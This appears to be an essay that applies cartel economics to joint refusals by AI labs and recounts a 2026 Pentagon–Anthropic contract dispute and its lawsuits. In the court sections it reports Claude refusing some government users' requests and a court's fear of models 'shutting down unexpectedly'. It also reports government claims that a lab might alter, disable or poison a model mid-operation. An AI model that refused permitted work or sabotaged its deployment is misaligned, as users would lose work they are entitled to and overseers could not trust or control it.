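Rivals can also look for indirect signs of cheating, and Stigler's main one was that a cheat wins business it would not otherwise have won. Labs may well notice when a customer moves to a rival, but not what work the rival then does. Buyers can also mislead them. Stigler remarked that buyers often invent offers to test the other sellers, and a ministry could just as easily tell Alder, falsely, that Birch has already signed.

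*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a game of dice to show how hard it can be to tell cheating from bad luck. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20 may have been unlucky, since this happens about one time in twelve with a fair die. A player who loses 400 rounds in 1,000 has almost certainly been cheated. Labs judging each other's conduct would have little evidence, like a player early in the game, because each year brings only a handful of contracts on the scale of the Pentagon's.

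In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter published an influential model of how firms can respond when they only suspect cheating. As Levenstein and Suslow describe it, firms can't observe one another's output, so when the price drops they don't know whether someone has cheated or demand has weakened. In either case, they respond with a price war, competing hard for a while. Nobody in the model cheats, because everyone fears the price war, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough, because without them firms would have a reason to cheat.

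The same reasoning gives discouraging results for the four labs. Suppose a real defection has a 50% chance of leaking in any given year, and the first leak ends the refusal for good. The critical discount factor is then 0.85. If there are also false rumours in 10% of the years when nobody has defected, it rises to 0.96. Once false rumours appear in more than about 13% of honest years, no lab is patient enough to keep to the refusal, because a false rumour is so likely to end it that there is little point in protecting it. The labs could instead respond to a rumour with a short suspension, which would make false alarms less damaging but would also deter real defectors less.

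In practice, successful cartels spend their effort on finding out what members are doing, and they try to avoid price wars. Levenstein and Suslow's survey describes how American sugar refiners met weekly and used their institute as a court where an accused firm could prove its innocence. It also describes the citric acid cartel, in which a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less. A third of the cartels in the 2010 study had such compensation schemes, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though this may partly be because unstable cartels have more to retaliate against.

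Labs could copy some of the tools that cartels use to keep members in line, though competition law forbids many of those tools. Pooling information makes cheating easier to detect. Stigler calculated that in an industry of ten firms and 100 customers, where 90% of customers normally stay loyal, a secret price-cutter could raise its sales by about 50% before any single rival became suspicious, but by only about 29% if the nine others pooled their information. He added that one of the firms pooling information may itself be cheating. Compensation works less well for a refusal, because a lab that has sold a surveillance system to a ministry can give up the money, but the ministry still has the system.

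### Who joins and who stays out

The analysis so far has assumed that every capable lab is a member. For groups that leave some firms outside, economists use two further tests, which come from work on cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983. A group is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Staying out of a price cartel is often attractive, because the outsider benefits from the high price without cutting its own output. In a 1973 paper about why "4 are few and 6 are many", Reinhard Selten showed that in a simple model of an industry, all the firms would join a cartel if there were four or fewer, but some would usually stay out if there were six or more.

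In the low-cost case with a single offer, no group of refusing labs is internally stable, because accepting the offer always pays better. In the high-cost case, where R is 80 and H is 150, two groups pass both stability tests. One is all four labs. The other is the pair that keeps refusing after the other two have sold, when refusing no longer prevents the use.

Scott Barrett reached a similarly gloomy result about environmental treaties in 1994. In his model, a treaty with no outside enforcer attracts many countries only when it would achieve little more than they would have done anyway. When cooperation would bring large gains, only a few countries sign. Those few still reduce total emissions by cutting their own, but a joint refusal by AI labs may change very little if even one capable lab outside the agreement is willing to sell.

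### How long cartels last

Cartels last several years on average, although Stigler's emphasis on cheating led many economists to expect them to fall apart quickly. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey reports averages of 3.7 to 10 years across studies of large samples, with many cartels collapsing within a year and some lasting for decades. Among 19 industries with detailed case histories, the average was 14 years but the median was six, because a few very long-lived cartels, such as the one in diamonds, raised the average.

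Most samples consist of cartels that the authorities caught, which may last longer or shorter than the rest. Very brief ones probably escape notice. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) avoids part of this problem by studying Finland between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal and could enter a public register. It also estimates what happened in years for which the register had no information. *Are Cartels Forever?* (Polemis, 2024) analyses the newest sample, which comes from a cartel database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

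| Study | Sample | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Levenstein and Suslow, 2010 | 81 international cartels convicted in the US or EU since 1990 | 8.1 (median 7) |
| Levenstein and Suslow, 2015 | 490 cartels prosecuted in the US, 1961–2013 | 6.15 |
| Hyytinen and colleagues | Legal Finnish manufacturing cartels, 1951–1990 | 8.5 (estimated) |
| Polemis | 180 international cartels in cases since 2012 | 6.2 (median 5) |

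The Finnish figure is the most useful for labs, because those cartels had to hold together but did not have to hide from the police. Hyytinen and colleagues estimated that a cartel had about an 88% chance of surviving from one year to the next. At that rate, roughly half of all cartels end within five and a half years. These lifespans overstate how long cartels are effective, because researchers usually date a cartel's end from when its members formally give up. Some cartels kept meeting long after they had stopped affecting prices, and a lab can similarly keep a red line in its policy after it has stopped affecting what the lab does.

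### What ends them

Cheating breaks up fewer agreements than the theory would suggest. In the case histories, new competitors were the main cause of break-up in just over a third of episodes. Quarrels over how to share the gains ended about a quarter, wars about 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Secret cheating ended fewer than 10%. Statistical studies of larger samples attribute break-ups to internal trouble more often, in 24% to 59% of cases, but they count cheating together with open disagreement.

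Outsiders can end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers had 3% of the world market for vitamin B6 in 1991 and 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. A single large outsider can have the same effect. Monsanto refused to join a cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed, and the cartel soon had little influence on the price. One of its members, Rhône-Poulenc, then reported it to the authorities in exchange for lenient treatment. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its other cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire market. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that it reported only the cartel that was no longer profitable.

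Almost 80% of the cartels in a 2010 sample ended when the authorities stepped in, but the researchers argue that in many of these cases a member was using the authorities to defect. Rhône-Poulenc did this when it reported the vitamin cartel. A lab deciding whether to abandon a joint refusal may make a similar calculation. If an outsider already supplies the use, a member that leaves has less to feel guilty about and less to lose.

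A price cartel can also work with more outsiders than a refusal can. De Beers, the diamond cartel's leading firm, still had about 80% of the market in 1994, after more than a century. A share that large is enough to raise prices, but labs with 80% of the market for capable models can't stop a ministry from buying from the labs that hold the other 20%.

### Less to lose

The comparison with a price cartel is weakest on the reward. Members of a price cartel earn money from it every year it holds, and they lose that income if it collapses. Labs earn nothing from holding to a refusal. Their payoff in the example is 0, and a collapse is worse than that only because of H and R.

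The size of H therefore decides whether the refusal can hold. If the public doesn't blame the industry for a rival's contract, and the labs' leaders don't mind much whether the surveillance happens, H is 0. With a contract of 200 and R at 30, all four labs then get 20 each by signing, and no amount of patience will make them refuse. H has to be above 20 before refusing is worthwhile. Each further 15 lowers the critical discount factor by 0.1, until at 170 a lab would not want to sign even if it were the only one. Unlike price-fixers, labs that refuse together have to care about people outside their agreement, or at least be hurt when the public blames the industry.

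Extra members also make a refusal easier to sustain, whereas they weaken a price cartel. Cartel members divide the reward for keeping the agreement, but labs that refuse divide the contract only after a collapse, so adding labs makes collapse worse for each of them. The critical discount factor is 0.83 with three labs, 0.73 with four and 0.66 with six. With two it doesn't exist, because each would get 10 after a collapse, which is better than refusing. This result deserves some caution, because every extra lab is another that might be short of money or good at keeping secrets, and the calculation assumes that H is the same for each lab however many there are.

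A very principled lab can therefore make the refusal less stable. If everyone knows that Alder will never sign, whatever the others do, only three labs would divide the contract after a collapse, so the critical discount factor for Birch, Cedar and Dogwood rises from 0.73 to 0.83. If Birch is equally firm, Cedar and Dogwood gain from a collapse and have no reason to hold back. A cartel holds together because everybody will cheat if anybody does. A price-fixer can threaten to cut prices with a clear conscience, but a lab would have to threaten to help the ministry read people's messages, and the labs most committed to the refusal are the least likely to do that.

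A better punishment would harm only the defector, not the citizens. Firms that meet in several markets can sometimes keep an agreement in one by threatening to withdraw cooperation in another. Labs already cooperate in ways that benefit them, such as sharing warnings about customers who copy their models. If this cooperation is worth 50 a year to each lab and would end along with the refusal, the critical discount factor falls from 0.73 to 0.55. But if the other three labs only expel the defector and go on refusing, the defector keeps 110 a year from the ministry, so membership must be worth more than 110 a year for expulsion to deter defection. Warnings about copying are unlikely to be worth that much, and the remaining labs would also lose whatever information the expelled lab would have shared.

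Better monitoring would also help, since it shortens the time in which a defector can profit. Cartels have often hired outsiders for this. Several European cartels sent their sales figures to Fides, a Swiss trust company, which compiled them and returned the totals. Polemis found that cartels with some kind of outside helper lasted longer, although the effect was smaller among the most durable ones. An auditor could do the same for labs if the buyer let it see the contracts. But monitoring only helps if the labs would rather keep the refusal than let it collapse, and a large enough contract would change that preference.

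## The Pentagon dispute of 2026

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented case of a lab refusing a use of its models that its rivals were free to allow. Because Anthropic sued, emails, memos and contract terms that would normally have stayed secret are now public. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, nearly all of which are uncontested.

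### The contract and its two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic offers to national security customers through partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

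Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these bans were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what military users typed. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

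Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded the two bans as a security risk. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

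### From the directive to the deadline

Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to surveillance on principle and also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

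Showing some flexibility hurt Anthropic. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael later wrote, in the memo justifying the designation, that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions. But if a lab can grant exceptions, a commander may need its permission in the middle of a battle, which is close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. A lab that allows no exceptions has no part in any particular operation, but it looks rigid.

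Hegseth's directive of 9 January made any lawful use, which had been a point of disagreement with one supplier, the rule for all of them. Its section on responsible AI included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject in an interview with *The New York Times*.

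Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

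Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

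Several agencies cut Anthropic off the same day, and others, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed within a week. Negotiations continued, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

### What OpenAI signed

On 27 February, Altman also told staff and the public that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, and Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. OpenAI revised the agreement's surveillance terms within days, while some customers boycotted ChatGPT over the deal.

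The table compares the known terms. The entries for xAI and Google rest on press reports.

| Lab | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned, even where the law allows it | Banned, even where the law allows them |
| OpenAI, first version | Limits tied to existing law, with nothing on purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
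| OpenAI, revised | Deliberate surveillance banned, including through purchased data | No change announced |
| Google | "Should not be used for" it | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

Suppose the Pentagon buys the phone-location records of ten million Americans from a data broker and wants a model to work out where each of them sleeps, worships and meets friends. Anthropic's terms forbid this. OpenAI's original terms probably allowed it if the purchase was lawful, but its revised terms forbid it if the purpose is to watch Americans. The revised terms may not cover a search for foreign agents that also profiles millions of Americans, which is why Warren asked about incidental surveillance.

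The companies' terms differ more on weapons. Anthropic's forbid using its models in a drone swarm that chooses its own targets, even when no law or policy requires a person to approve them. Under OpenAI's terms, only the company's decision to keep its models on cloud servers would prevent that use.

The two companies' explanations of the difference barely address each other. OpenAI focuses on enforcement and faults its rivals for relying mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings largely support that criticism of Anthropic, which had a strict ban but no way to check whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

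Amodei questioned what the Pentagon had agreed to. In an internal memo of 27 February, later published by The Information, he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging "just straight up lies". According to Lin's summary of the memo, Amodei believed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines.

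Anthropic made the stronger promise, but OpenAI had the stronger means of keeping its promise. The promise comes first for a joint refusal, because good monitoring of a narrow ban will only show that the customer is complying with that ban. A contract that combined Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's arrangements would have been better than either.

The comparison also casts doubt on the Pentagon's fear, stated in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could not have done this, because it handed over a finished model and had no access to it afterwards. According to the published descriptions, the Pentagon allowed OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had, since OpenAI can update its own classifiers. Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on the law, and OpenAI gave that up.

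### The other labs and the May agreements

On 1 May the Pentagon announced the eight suppliers for its classified networks. Three of the four main American labs were among them, counting xAI as part of SpaceX.

Of the other five, NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly rent out computing power on which other companies' models can run. They still matter to a refusal because, if a cloud company hosts a model whose weights anyone can download, the Pentagon can use that model without asking the lab that made it.

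The department has not published any of the eight contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's revised sentence on surveillance carried over into its May agreement, whether any other supplier obtained a similar one, or who would decide whether a customer had broken it. The labs may not know one another's terms either. Each could believe it had better protection than its rivals, or wrongly conclude that the others had all given in.

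### Two designations

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. The laws look similar but define the risk differently, as a comparison of Lin's order with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
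| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the agency may bar | Supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
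| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Both laws require the Pentagon to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets it bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth had done in his post.

Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The contract it had been negotiating over was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave this little weight because an injunction was protecting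 the company by then.

### The California case

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still drop Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose as Anthropic dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. But the two restrictions had alarmed nobody in the two years they had been in place. Lin also held that the government had violated due process by barring Anthropic without first giving it notice or a chance to respond.

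Lin held that, under the statute, a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary who might commit sabotage. The Pentagon also broke its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

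The government's explanation changed during the case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of future model updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a secretly poisoned version. Lin noted that the department tests every new model before using it and decides for itself when to install one. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

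Anthropic lost one substantial claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin ruled against it on some claims about agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on, but agreed to expedite it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

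At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges worried about Claude itself. Gregory Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her calling the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

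On 25 September the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, joined by Rao, reasoned that the department could not be sure Claude would follow instructions. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model as well as its contracts, and these had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Reuters quoted it.

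Lin had looked at what appear to be the same episodes and given them little weight. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

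Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. "Any person" is a much broader category than an adversary, and a supplier could perhaps "manipulate" a system without the hostile intent that "subvert" implies. But the wording can't explain the split over free speech, since both courts had to decide whether Anthropic's speech had caused the punishment. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin thought the timing suggested that the speech had caused the punishment, since private talks had stayed cordial throughout and the punishment came a day after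 Amodei's public refusal.

Both readings fit the dates, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. Michael's email of 4 March seems to me harder to fit with the majority's account, because a department that feared sabotage would have had little reason to offer the suspected saboteur a new contract the day after designating it. The majority's point about predictability is stronger. A supplier that has announced which lawful orders it objects to poses a risk that a silent one doesn't, even if their models are equally opaque.

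Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the designation, so she did not reach the question of free speech. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

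Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's judgment. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

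Both judgments stand for now. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, but the California judgment bars the government from carrying out Trump's wider ban or Hegseth's order to contractors.

### How long the military kept using Claude

The Pentagon went on using Claude for more than six months after calling it a danger. Hegseth's post required Anthropic to keep providing its services during the transition. A memo of 5 March from the department's chief information officer ordered every component to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The California injunction then reduced some of the pressure to remove them. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* described the administration as reportedly letting government staff and contractors keep using Claude.

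Some agencies even adopted more of Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations for defensive work. According to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. In September, about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Claude, and officials expected to finish moving it to other systems by October.

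The delay shows how much a buyer can depend on a leading lab. It does not show that the refusal delayed the two banned uses, because the Pentagon was using Claude for work that Anthropic was happy to support. If OpenAI and Google had also insisted on Anthropic's terms in February, the Pentagon would have had to move that work to xAI and any other vendors it could find, during a war. It might have done so, but Hegseth's warning that he had many other vendors would have been much less convincing.

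### Whether the refusal held

AI labs did not coordinate a refusal in 2026. That would have required several labs to refuse while counting on one another, and none of the evidence suggests that they did. Anthropic was offering to hand its work to a competitor months before the deadline. Altman had called the labs' positions independent, so OpenAI broke no promise to Anthropic. Still, people who read his statement as a pledge of support had reason to feel misled.

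The two labs' refusals were parallel only under some meanings of "red line". OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two uses, and for a few hours neither had agreed to supply its models for them. But Anthropic was refusing certain acts, while OpenAI was mostly refusing acts that the law or the department already restricted. Labs can agree on the name of a forbidden use much more easily than on its definition, so a public statement of shared red lines is weak evidence of a shared refusal until the labs publish the wording they would sign.

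Anthropic's refusal held by the three tests of survival. It signed nothing that permitted the two uses and did not reinterpret its terms, even at the risk of losing billions of dollars. The industry as a whole did worse. xAI accepted a contract with no known exceptions, so the industry fails the first test unless xAI counts as an outsider, which it probably should. OpenAI and Google still named the red lines in their contracts but tied them to the law or gave up the power to enforce them. There is no public evidence either way on the remaining test, whether anyone has supplied models for the two uses.

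Anthropic's refusal did change some things. The Pentagon had demanded a contract without limits, but days later it accepted one from OpenAI that mentioned both red lines, and then a revision on purchased data, the gap Amodei had described. Hegseth had said that no other vendor ever raised these concerns, so it is reasonable to give the public quarrel some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's staff and customers were also pressing the company, and the department may have agreed to the wording because it required it to give up so little.

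The refusal also drew public attention to the terms. Before February, few people outside the Pentagon and the labs knew that the any-lawful-use clause existed. By the summer, a senator was asking about its exceptions by name, and employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The D.C. Circuit's list of Anthropic's supporters names no rival lab.

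The refusal may have made the next one harder, though. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for declining a contract term the Pentagon considers essential to national security, even if it can't show that the supplier intended any harm. Unless the full court disagrees, exclusion is now a likely consequence for a lab that sets the same limits.

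## How a government buyer can break a refusal, and its case for doing so

Cartel theory usually assumes many buyers, each too small to influence the sellers. The interior ministry in the earlier examples was nearly as passive, since it made every lab the same offer and waited. A real government can approach the labs one at a time, offer them different terms and punish any that refuse. Unlike any other customer, it can also change the rules the labs operate under.

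### Buying the labs one by one

The economic argument comes from research on exclusive contracts. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley asked why customers would sign contracts that keep a monopolist's rival out of the market, when they would all be better off if the rival came in. The rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, so a customer who expects the others to sign expects no rival and loses nothing by signing too. In 2000 Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that a monopolist who can offer customers different terms doesn't need them to expect this. It can pay generously to sign up enough customers to keep the rival out, and the rest then gain nothing by refusing.

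A buyer can do the same to sellers. Suppose the ministry now offers Alder, Birch and Cedar separate contracts in the high-cost case, where a signer loses 80 in reputation and any sale costs every lab 150. A lab that expects to be the only signer needs more than 230, but one that expects another lab to sign will accept anything above 80, because it will lose the 150 anyway.

| How the ministry buys from all three | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Total |
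|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every lab enough to sign alone | 231 | 231 | 231 | 693 |
| Pays one lab enough to sign alone | 231 | 81 | 81 | 393 |
| Pays every lab the low price, and each expects the others to sign | 81 | 81 | 81 | 243 |

In the bottom row, each lab ends up at −149, compared with 0 if all three had refused. That row pessimistically assumes that the labs won't all refuse, although at a price of 81 they would also be content to refuse together.

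The ministry can get the low price without any pessimism among the labs if it approaches them one at a time. Suppose the system is worth 300 to the ministry and one supplier is enough. If Alder and Birch both refused, the ministry would pay Cedar 231, and Cedar would sign. Birch can work out that refusing wouldn't save it from the loss of 150, so it would sign for 81 if Alder refused. Alder can work this out too, so it signs for 81 at the start. The ministry only has to be willing to pay 231, and none of the labs has misjudged anything.

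Even if Cedar won't sign at any price, the ministry can get Alder for 81 by keeping Birch for last. The price jumps to 231 only if a single lab is willing to sign. How much the ministry values the system matters more. If it were worth 200, the ministry couldn't afford Cedar at the end, so Birch would have no reason to give in, and neither would Alder. The example favors the ministry by assuming it knows what each lab would lose, but the Pentagon presumably has a fair idea of which labs need the work.

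### The same clause for every supplier

A government can break a joint refusal without paying labs unequally, by demanding identical terms from all of them, as Hegseth's January directive did for defence contracts. An official who has publicly ruled out exceptions can't easily grant one to the first lab that asks, and each lab that accepts the terms makes those still refusing look more unreasonable.

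Civilian agencies nearly got a similar clause. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts used across the federal government, released a draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

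The draft would not have required companies to retrain their models, so a refusal that came from training would have survived, but one that came from a usage policy, or a filter enforcing it, presumably would not. Labs couldn't have avoided the clause by selling through a partner, because the contractor would have been responsible for the model's supplier. However, an agency and its contractor could have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order, so one lab might have obtained an exception without its rivals finding out.

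The draft also banned foreign AI, which would have weakened the government's bargaining position against a joint refusal. An agency that can't buy Qwen or GLM-5 has fewer alternatives if the American labs refuse.

Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA published a revision without the broad licence, open for comment until early August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work described in each contract. Suppliers had complained about several parts of the draft, so the licence may not have been GSA's main reason for revising it. Still, a uniform demand is weaker than separate deals in one way, because it reaches every supplier at once. GSA also asked for comments, which gave companies an open and lawful way to object to the same words. Hegseth, by contrast,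 issued the Pentagon's version as a directive to his own staff.

### Suppliers in reserve

In the example, Alder signs for little because the buyer can turn to Birch or Cedar. Hegseth made the same point to Amodei in February when he mentioned his many other vendors, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. This is not sinister in itself. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that restrictions on how customers use a technology are extremely common, and that a buyer who dislikes one contract can look for another.

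A reserve of other suppliers also helps the buyer after the contract is signed. If the Pentagon breaks the contract's terms, OpenAI's remedy is to end the contract. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, thinks this is the only way OpenAI could force the department to comply. It would be a serious threat to a customer with one supplier, but a customer with eight can let the lab leave and keep using the others.

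A government can replace a lab that refuses only if other suppliers are ready. Before the February deadline, a senior defence official complained to Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". A buyer without a ready replacement has more reason to compromise, or to frighten the next lab out of refusing.

### A penalty for the first refuser

The Pentagon chose intimidation. The same official promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", which Duffy reads as retaliatory language.

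A penalty for refusing can get a lab to sign just as a payment can, and it usually costs the buyer less. In the example, a lab that expects to be the only signer wants more than 230 to sign. If the ministry can impose a penalty of 150 for refusing, the same lab will sign for anything over 80. Unlike a payment, a threat that succeeds costs the buyer nothing, because it only has to carry out the threat if the lab still refuses.

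The Pentagon's threat failed with Anthropic, which risked far more revenue than the contract was worth. No lab thinking only of revenue would have made that choice. But every other supplier can see from a penalty on this scale what it might lose by refusing. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, partly because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before officials had begun the formal process. Chatham House thought that Hegseth's wider threat, to stop military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic at all, could put any company that needs Amazon's cloud and NVIDIA's chips out of business.

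Penalties can hurt the buyer too. Four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that if an agency can turn a dispute over contract terms into a security finding, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes members searching social media posts to work out whether they had to rebuild their products. A lab that saw this might decide never to work for the Pentagon, which would leave the department with fewer backup suppliers. The public can also reward a lab that refuses. Downloads of Claude rose after the dispute, according to Chatham House, though it would take a very large number of extra subscriptions to replace billions in lost business.

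### Wording a signer can defend

A buyer can also make signing less embarrassing for a lab. Suppose the ministry lets Birch announce that its red line is in the contract, and this cuts Birch's reputation loss from 80 to 30. Once Birch believes that another lab will sign, it will sign for 31 instead of 81. The ministry gives up nothing if the contract forbids only what the law already forbids.

OpenAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause and announced three red lines, Anthropic's two plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. The later sentence on purchased data did restrict the Pentagon, but a buyer benefits most from wording that sounds like a ban to the lab's staff and adds nothing to existing law.

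Such wording also puts pressure on any lab still refusing. When OpenAI said it had secured the same protections Anthropic wanted, and more, Anthropic seemed to be holding out over phrasing, because few people outside the negotiations could tell how the terms differed.

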